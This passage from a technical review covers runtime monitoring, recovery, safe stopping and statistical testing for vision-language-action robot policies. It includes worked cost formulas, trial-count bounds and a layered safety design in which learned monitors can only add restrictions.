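They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus for 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed. At the end of each executed part of a chunk, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They restored 10,083 of these states and ran 128,340 continuations, or branches, from them. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 branches, and all reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly.

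In some branches, the policy continued. In others, a fixed script froze the arm for 8 steps, lowered and released any object the gripper was holding, pulled the arm back and let it settle. The policy then resumed. The script took 20 or 30 steps and used no camera images.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran at least four branches per response from each state, with small random changes to the arm's movements. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success, the lower quartile of the plausible success rates, was at least 50%. Two successes in four branches are therefore not enough. The last recoverable state in an episode is its recoverability horizon.

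On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 episodes. If the policy continued, only 14 of these episodes contained any recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44 of 220. When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 episodes contained a recoverable state, and the median horizon moved to step 64. The other 32 episodes had no recoverable state under either response.

The horizon often passed before anything looked wrong. In episodes where the robot dropped an object, the horizon with continuation came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A monitor that waits for a visible drop would therefore be too late to save many of these episodes.

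Real monitors were often late too. With continuation as the response, each raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. One monitor, which counted the steps since the gripper last moved appreciably, raised its alarms at step 133 on average. This lateness wasn't entirely due to the monitors, because alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

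The scripted recovery did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response, but the median horizon was earlier with the script (step 70) than without it (step 90). For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers weakened with random movements, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Developers therefore have to test each response with the policy they will use it with.

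All 262 failures were episodes that ran out of time, and every branch kept the original deadline, so some "unrecoverable" states may only have needed more time. The results also don't show how early an alarm must come to prevent an injury. A tester could measure that with the same branching method by counting hard contacts instead of successes.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on, because needless interventions also have a cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting costs no more than never intervening:

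f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never).

They measure every cost in resets, so one reset costs 1. The symbols are:

- p: the share of episodes that fail without intervention
- d: the share of those failures that trigger an alarm
- c: the cost of one time step
- T_f: the average length of the failures that trigger an alarm
- t_d: the average time of the alarm in those episodes
- C_never: the average cost of completing the task, including resets and new attempts, if nobody intervenes
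- Δ: the cost of a false alarm before the new attempt begins, minus the cost of letting the episode finish.

If false alarms come at time t_fa on average, in episodes that would have succeeded at time T_s, then

Δ = 1 + c·(t_fa − T_s).

The main fraction is the time saved by ending failures early divided by the extra time lost to a false alarm, which wastes a good attempt and requires another.

Suppose 10% of episodes at the cup table fail. A failed episode costs 1 and a successful one costs 0.5. The monitor detects every failure immediately, and its false alarms also come at the start. Δ is then 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Without intervention, a failure costs 1 for the wasted time, 1 for the reset and C_never for the new attempt, so

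C_never = 0.9·0.5 + 0.1·(1 + 1 + C_never),

which gives 0.72. The break-even rate is (0.1/0.9)·1/(0.5 + 0.72), or about 9%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' main tests left much less room for false alarms, because they counted a typical successful episode as equivalent to only 0.1 resets. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even with false alarms in only 2.8% to 3.3% of good episodes for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that counted steps without movement had a break-even rate of 1.0%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%, although the researchers had set its threshold for 5%.

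Standard detection measures did not reveal this problem. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, they favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations reliably lowered the cost compared with never intervening. Some monitors did give a net benefit in separate tests of the weakened policies, where failures were more common. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit on the main tests.

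All of these costs are delays. The formula can be extended to harm by adding a cost H for each failure that the monitor doesn't stop. H joins the time saved in the numerator and also raises C_never. If H is 10 in the cup table example, C_never rises to 1.83, and the break-even rate becomes

(0.1/0.9)·(1 + 10)/(0.5 + 1.83),

or about 52%. The same monitor on the same robot could thus justify false alarms in 9% of good episodes if failure means delay, and in about half of them if failure means injury.

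For OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor that counted steps without movement would break even if each failure it caught would otherwise have caused harm equal to about 0.6 resets. This assumes the alarm comes before the harm, which is doubtful when it comes more than halfway through the episode.

Stopping can also cause harm. If each stop in the cup table example has an expected harm of 2, perhaps because the arm sometimes spills hot coffee, the break-even rate falls from 52% to 23%. A gentler response to false alarms raises the rate again. A designer could therefore set a low threshold for slowing the arm and a higher one for abandoning the attempt, but only for hazards that leave enough time for the second step.

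### Comparing repairs before choosing one

*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses a repair by predicting the result of each available response. It does this at regular points in the episode, without waiting for an alarm.

ForkCast compares three options. The policy can continue with its current plan. The head camera can move to a better viewpoint, from which the policy makes a new plan. Or a motion planner can send the arm to the object's current position and close the gripper. For each option, a world model predicts the head camera's encoded image 64 control steps later, and a small network estimates task progress from that prediction.

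The tests used π0.5 on five simulated two-armed tasks. The object slipped by 4 centimetres in some episodes and was hidden from the camera by a thin pillar in others. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 30 episodes in each of the first three columns. "Best in hindsight" tries every option from the same state and keeps the one that made the most progress.

| Response | No disturbance | Object slipped | Object hidden | Both disturbances combined |
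|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 53.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Fixed camera repair | 36.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Fixed arm repair | 70.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| ForkCast | 76.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Best in hindsight | 83.3 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Neither fixed repair worked best for both disturbances, which supports choosing between them. However, ForkCast outperformed the arm repair by only about five episodes in 60, and the 95% intervals overlap widely. ForkCast also came close to the best choice in hindsight, so better predictions would add little here. Most disturbed episodes failed even with the best available choices, so saving them would require better repairs.

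The method is too slow to protect a moving hand. Its calculation takes 1.44 seconds on average, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 72 centimetres in that time. Moving the camera to new viewpoints adds further delay before every decision, including decisions to continue. Both repairs also need a working camera, because ForkCast locates the object in the camera's images. They can help if a pillar hides the cup, but not if the camera's cable comes loose.

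ForkCast also ranks its options by task progress alone. If the person's hand is beside the cup, the option that makes the most progress may also bring the gripper closest to the hand.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual last resort for an arm bolted to a table, but it can be dangerous if the arm is holding something. Cutting the power may release the load, as Gao and colleagues point out, unless the gripper stays closed without power. Stopping with the power on avoids this, but the arm may then keep pressing on a trapped hand.

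Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying a mug could set it down as a fallback. This requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. The cup table's height never changes, so the arm could lower the cup using only its joint sensors. It would still need a sensor other than the failed camera to check that no hand is underneath.

A walking robot can't switch off after an alarm, because it will fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Ordinary machine safety assumes a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid robot has to keep balancing to stay safe. Braking too hard can also topple it. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot must usually put that foot down first.

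Ding and colleagues built a safety system for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the worst-case total with detection and communication was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the width of the workspace.

They also cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials can't rule out a true failure rate of about 20%. For comparison, the switches that cut the power in a conventional Siemens emergency stop fail dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. Nobody has established a failure rate for the G1's balance controller, so the complete system can't yet meet the usual certification standards.

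A humanoid can't always stop safely, so it needs a monitor that predicts whether it can. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) start simulations from states that a real robot passed through, run the fallback controller from each, and record whether the robot reaches a stable standing posture without falling or colliding. A network trained on these results estimates the chance of a safe stop during operation. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops while it can still do so safely. Like RESCUE's horizon, the chance of a safe stop depends on the response as well as the state, so a new fallback controller requires a new monitor.

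In Sun and colleagues' fallback, the robot ends with both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside its body. That posture would suit an empty-handed robot better than one carrying coffee, which would need its own fallback and tests.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) also consider what to do once the robot can no longer stop upright. They train one estimator on whether stops succeeded and another on physical signs such as height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop upright only if several consecutive readings from both estimators are favourable. Otherwise, its joints switch to damping, which resists motion and softens the fall.

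In simulation, their stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 episodes that began from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit for reliable stopping was around 2 to 3 m/s. The estimators approved 3.89% of the stops that went on to fail. A designer could reduce this risk in advance by limiting the robot's speed near people.

The controller and its estimators use only measurements of the robot's own body, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, so they still work when every camera has failed. They can't steer a fall away from a person, because they have no information about where people are.

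### Calling a person and returning control

A person can recognise problems that neither the policy nor the monitor can, but needs time to take over. Gao and colleagues therefore require a limit on the handover delay, and a safe way for the robot to wait if that delay is longer than the time left before harm. The arm at the cup table, for example, could stay still with the cup resting on the surface.

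ThriftyDAgger, one method that Gao and colleagues describe, has a robot ask for help when several versions of its policy disagree or the predicted chance of failure is high. This prediction covers failure at the task, not physical harm. The method sets its thresholds to match how often a supervisor is willing to intervene. In a study with ten people who supervised simulated robots while playing a memory game, it improved both the robots' work and the people's scores.

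A supervising program can also coordinate the fallbacks. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts monitoring, recovery and human override in a layer separate from the agent that plans the robot's actions. In simulation, the layer cut the rate of unsafe continuation after a change in conditions from 100% to 22.2%. Its recovery procedures succeeded 90.7% of the time, so the remaining danger came largely from problems it failed to detect.

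The robot also needs a rule for restarting. In Ding and colleagues' system, the robot stays stopped until a person has cleared the area and pressed a reset button. Automatic restarting is more convenient, and ISO/TS 15066 allows it after some monitored stops under defined conditions. After a camera fault, the robot should discard the rest of the old action chunk and, at a minimum, get fresh images and recheck the workspace before it moves again.

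## Testing the layer and comparing it with runtime assurance

A monitor, a correction and a fallback can each work well alone but fail together as a layer. At the cup table, an accurate alarm and a reliable stop don't help if the arm hits the person's wrist before the alarm comes. Developers therefore need to test the whole layer on a moving robot, with a dummy hand in place of a real one. Established runtime assurance also needs such tests, but it relies on a proof as well.

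### A test procedure

1. State the hazard and the claim.
2. Hold out whole tasks, scenes and kinds of visual change.
3. Run the layer in closed loop, so that its interventions affect the robot.
4. Compare it with the bare policy, a plain re-run and a simple rule.
5. Count harm as well as success.
6. Inject faults into the layer itself.
7. Measure the longest delay.

A testable claim specifies the hazard, the conditions and the limit. For example, a claim could be that the arm stops before touching the person's hand in at least 99% of cases when glare, a covered lens or a frozen image hides the hand. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down what each learned component assumes about its sensors, its surroundings and its response time, so that testers can check those assumptions. The claim should also cover restarts, because Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people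 and robots in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%.

Holding out single episodes is not enough, because a test episode that starts from a familiar state can nearly repeat a training episode. This may have happened in Mahato and Ren's early-warning study of OpenVLA. The test could also use image faults that the monitor was not trained on, such as glare and frozen images if the training used blur and black rectangles. The developer should set the threshold and the alarm rule before looking at the test episodes.

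Recordings can show when an alarm would have come, but every intervention changes the images that follow, so only a closed-loop test can show its effect. The timing of the fault matters too, and a test that injected only late faults would greatly understate the hazard. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start of an episode, and it disturbed other objects in 42.7% of those episodes. When the camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 69.3% of episodes and disturbed other objects in 5.3%.

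Comparing the layer with a plain re-run matters because a policy can succeed on a second attempt by chance, as Sheng and colleagues found. Comparing it with a simple rule, such as a time-out or a permanently lower speed limit, shows whether the benefit requires a learned component. Halving the arm's speed may prevent as many collisions as the monitor does, and a speed limit is easier to verify.

Success rates can also rank policies in the wrong order for safety. On LIBERO, Fan and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA. But it stayed within every safety limit in only 72.0% of episodes, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA. They also measure the severity of each violation. For contact forces above the limit of 200 newtons, the severity is

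min(1, (force − 200) / 200).

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although each counts as one violation. Testers need several measures of harm because a remedy can improve one and worsen another. Suh and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 that lacks proprioception on black wrist images. With a frozen wrist camera, it then exceeded a joint speed limit in 0.39% of steps, down from 2.93%, but touched things it should not have in 9.98% of steps, up from 5.91%.

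Testers should then break the layer on purpose, for example by crashing the monitor's program, freezing its score at a normal value, delaying its features or blocking the fallback. A separate timer should treat a missing or outdated score as an alarm. Testers should also include faults that don't start in the camera. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) shows that VLA policies are vulnerable to joint faults such as wear or damage. The camera image may look normal while the arm no longer moves as commanded, so a monitor on the vision encoder could miss the fault.

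The delay runs from the moment the hazard appears until the arm is still. It includes the wait for a new image and a new run of the policy, the computation, any persistence rule and the braking. Suppose a monitor requires three seconds of abnormal scores, as OGAM does. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 1.5 metres before the alarm. With the delay of 0.2 seconds and the deceleration of 2 m/s² from the earlier braking example, the stopping distance is

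0.5·(3 + 0.2) + 0.5² / (2·2) = 1.66 metres.

Without the persistence rule, the stopping distance is 16 centimetres. The table is only a metre wide, so with the rule in place the monitor can't prevent a collision with a hand at that speed. To stop within 30 centimetres, the arm would have to move at about 9 centimetres a second or slower.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the layer fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

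(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for self-driving cars. The table gives exact bounds.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A robot that stops correctly in 50 out of 50 trials could still fail almost 6% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Gao and colleagues give an upper bound of 16.8% for 20 trials without a failure. They use a two-sided interval, which gives a higher bound than a one-sided interval.

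If an episode lasts 10 seconds and resetting the table takes 20 seconds, then 3,000 trials take 25 hours, which is feasible. But the usual reliability requirement for robot safety functions is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that by testing alone, a single robot would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure.

Injecting faults reduces the number of trials needed. If the camera fails in 1% of episodes and the layer fails to protect the hand in at most 6% of those, both failures occur together in at most 0.06% of episodes. Fifty injected-fault trials in which the layer never fails could support this figure, but only if the 1% estimate is right and the injected faults resemble real ones. A monitor that reads the policy's activations needs new trials whenever the policy changes, because the old trials tested a different system.

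Comparing two systems takes many trials too. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, estimates that ten episodes leave a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for a claim about a single task. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. Harm is usually rarer than failure, so comparing rates of harm takes more trials. By the same calculation, showing that a layer cuts the rate of harmful episodes from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 episodes with the layer and 900 without it.

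A success rate means little without the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. Their success rates differ by almost 19 points, but the paper estimates an 11% chance that the policy with the lower rate is actually better.

Testers can save trials with a sequential test, which lets them stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that takes 80 trials to establish from success and failure but only 18 from a continuous score. At the cup table, testers could record the smallest distance between the gripper and the dummy hand, which distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) instead combines a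 few real trials with many simulated ones. These methods reduce the number of real trials needed for comparisons, but showing that the rate of harm is below a very low limit still requires a great deal of evidence or a proof.

### Why correlated episodes count for less

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials may be correlated when they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous period of operation. For example, 100 trials with the same cup in the same place under the same lamp provide little more information than the first few. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates such bounds for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For this reason, it draws a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode.

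A rough correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each set-up and ρ is the correlation between results from the same set-up. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials, with 100 in each of 30 set-ups, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the trials count as only about 275 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

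ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures, because every result is the same. A cautious developer could therefore count only the 30 set-ups. With no failures in 30 set-ups, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* uses the number of objects as the sample size instead of the number of trials. Testing 20 new cups five times each can leave the success rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and reducing this to ten points takes about 93 cups. Camera frames are an even worse unit to count, since 3,000 frames at 30 per second cover only 100 seconds of operation.

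### When the policy and its monitor fail together

A monitor that reads the policy's own encoder misses whatever the encoder fails to represent. If the encoder produces almost the same tokens for a beige sleeve on a beige table as for a bare table, the policy may move as if nobody were there, and the monitor may give a normal score. A better threshold can't prevent this common-cause failure.

Let p be the probability that each component fails and ρ the correlation between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues show that both fail with a probability of about

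ρ·p + p².

If p is 1% and the failures are independent, both components fail in 0.01% of cases. If ρ is 0.6, both fail in about 0.6% of cases, or 60 times as often. When the policy fails to respond to the hand, the monitor also misses the hand about 60% of the time.

A separate encoder avoids faults specific to the policy's own encoder, but separate networks often make the same errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when they were trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they were trained on different ones. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. On another data set, where the two networks received views of a three-dimensional digit from different angles, the correlation was about 0.25. These were toy tasks, but the results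 suggest that giving the second network a different view reduces shared errors more than changing the network does.

Larger models also share errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models on questions about images. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

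In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) directly compared frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and a newer version of SigLIP, mostly on medical images. They trained a classifier on each of 11 encoders, one with random weights, to recognise findings in chest X-rays. They then examined 263 difficult cases in which most encoders had represented an X-ray with a finding as more similar to X-rays without that finding than to others with it.

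| Rule | Difficult findings missed | False alarms on X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, on average | 42.6% | 52.7% |
| Majority vote | 41.8% | 54.4% |
| Alarm if any classifier raises one | 4.9% | 88.0% |

The last rule worked so well only because the classifiers did not all miss the same cases, but using those differences caused far too many false alarms for a robot. The overlap also depended on the images. Pairs of encoders shared difficult cases significantly more often than chance in 92% of the chest comparisons, but only 24% of the bird species comparisons.

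Shared training data can cause such overlaps. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that networks with different architectures all became sensitive to traces of image compression when those traces matched the labels in the training data. Encoders can also share a weakness in representing space. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether an encoder can identify which of four views contradicts the others. CLIP, DINOv2 and other encoders scored about 17% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The test picked the view whose features were least similar to the rest, so it may have wrongly picked a genuine view from an unusual angle. A trained probe might do better with the same features.

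*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples of three independently trained vision-language models confidently choosing the same wrong answer. The examples were found by searching for such cases, so they show that shared errors happen but not how often.

These studies did not test robot policies and their monitors. A developer can test them by injecting the same faults into both and counting how often the monitor misses the hand when the policy does. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that two components' failures have a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Adding a second component may make the robot safer, but the developer still needs a large test.

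The remedies differ in what they still share with the policy:

| Remedy | What it may still share | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder on the same camera | Camera, lighting and training data | A hand hidden by glare, or one that both encoders represent poorly |
| Depth sensor | Line of sight and sometimes sensitivity to sunlight | A hand behind the cup or the arm |
| Force sensor | Power supply and robot controller | Any danger before contact |
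| Geometric check | The sensor that supplies the positions | A wrong goal, such as taking the wrong cup |

For detecting the person's hand, a depth sensor is a better choice than another encoder on the same camera, and a force limit protects the person if both the camera and the depth sensor fail. A monitor can also check for inconsistent actions and a lack of progress, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), without needing examples of failure. This may reveal problems that the encoder's features don't, but a camera fault can still affect both the actions and the monitor.

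Li and colleagues note in their VLA safety survey that deliberately crafted images can also mislead a policy through its visual encoder. A monitor that uses the same encoder may fail along with the policy.

### Comparing four kinds of protection

The table compares the methods at their current stage of development. The column on learned filters includes geometric filters that locate obstacles with neural networks.

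| | Monitoring representations | Steering representations | Learned filters | Classical runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it claims | A limited false-alarm rate, with failure detection measured in tests | A probe's estimate stays within a chosen range | It replaces or changes actions that it predicts to be dangerous | The machine stays within its safe set |
| What it assumes | New episodes resemble the calibration episodes | The quantity that the probe reads also controls the action | The model represents the hazard and predicts it correctly | The state estimate and the model of motion are correct within known limits, and the fallback works |
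| Delay | Often under a millisecond to compute, plus up to half a second for new activations and up to 3 seconds for persistence | Until the policy produces its next action chunk | From under a millisecond for a simple geometric calculation to about 50 milliseconds with object tracking | At most about 4 milliseconds in a test on a wheeled robot, plus sensor and braking delays |
| Hazards it covers | Camera faults, stalled movements and some approaching task failures | Wrong objects, poor grasps and some harmful instructions | Collisions, spills and other outcomes that the model has learned | Dangers that engineers can define by distance, speed or force |
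| How it fails under shift | It gives a dangerous scene a normal score, or alarms constantly | The estimate changes but the movement does not, or other behaviour breaks | It misplaces the hazard or predicts a safe outcome that doesn't happen | The proof no longer applies when sensor errors or movements exceed the assumed limits |

Classical runtime assurance offers the strongest evidence that a robot won't hit a hand, because its claim is about the robot's motion itself. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied it to one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their system calculates all the states the car could reach over a short period. If any overlap with an obstacle or another car's predicted positions, a safety controller takes over.

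The guarantee still depends on predicting what others will do. Musau and colleagues assume that the other car keeps its speed and direction during that short period, which would be a poor assumption for a person's hand.

The main weakness of classical assurance is that someone has to express the hazard as a condition it can check. An engineer could add a rule against setting a cup of cleaning fluid among the drinks, but the robot would still need learned perception to recognise the fluid.

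Learned layers can cover some semantic hazards like this one, which depend on what an object is. Steering and concept suppression reduced such hazards in tests, but they give no guarantee for an unfamiliar object or a new camera fault. When no geometric rule covers a hazard, a learned layer that catches most cases is better than no protection, as long as it doesn't weaken collision protection.

### A layered design that can only add caution

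A designer can combine the two approaches by letting the learned layer add restrictions on the robot but never relax one. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar division of responsibility, in which learned models act as assistants and independent components check their outputs wherever engineers can specify what is correct.

| Component | What it may do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own safety functions | Limit force and speed, and stop the arm | Depend on the policy or its monitor |
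| Distance filter with its own sensor | Change or reject a command | Raise the robot's force or speed limits |
| Learned monitor | Request a lower speed or a stop, or delay a restart | Cancel a stop or exempt an object from the distance filter |
| Steering and visual correction | Change the action that the policy proposes | Bypass a check or remove the original image from the monitor's input |

For speed, the rule is

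permitted speed = min(limit from the distance filter, limit from the learned monitor).

Suppose the distance filter allows 0.4 m/s. If the monitor detects a camera fault and sets its own limit to 0.1 m/s, the arm slows to 0.1 m/s. If the monitor misses the fault, the limit stays at 0.4 m/s, the same as without the monitor. When the hand comes closer and the distance filter lowers its limit to 0.1 m/s, the monitor's score cannot raise it.

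Steering and visual correction can help the robot finish its task, but they need the same restriction. The distance filter has to check every movement they produce, using measurements from its own sensor.

Adding restrictions doesn't always make the robot safer. Stopping can itself cause harm, so the learned monitor must not block a fallback that engineers have checked for the situation. If a designer reduces the distance margin because the monitor tested well, the robot loses the protection that was supposed to remain when the monitor fails.

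Developers can test the separation by replacing the learned monitor with a program that produces random scores, constant normal scores or constant alarms. The arm may slow down or stop working, but it should never exceed the limits set by the distance filter or the robot's own safety functions. Developers can also inspect the few lines of code that combine the limits.

This separation also makes the evidence for each part more manageable. The independent protections need proof and reliability data strong enough to support the claim about injury. For the learned layer, tests have to show a worthwhile reduction in the remaining hazards, which may take hundreds or thousands of episodes instead of millions of hours.
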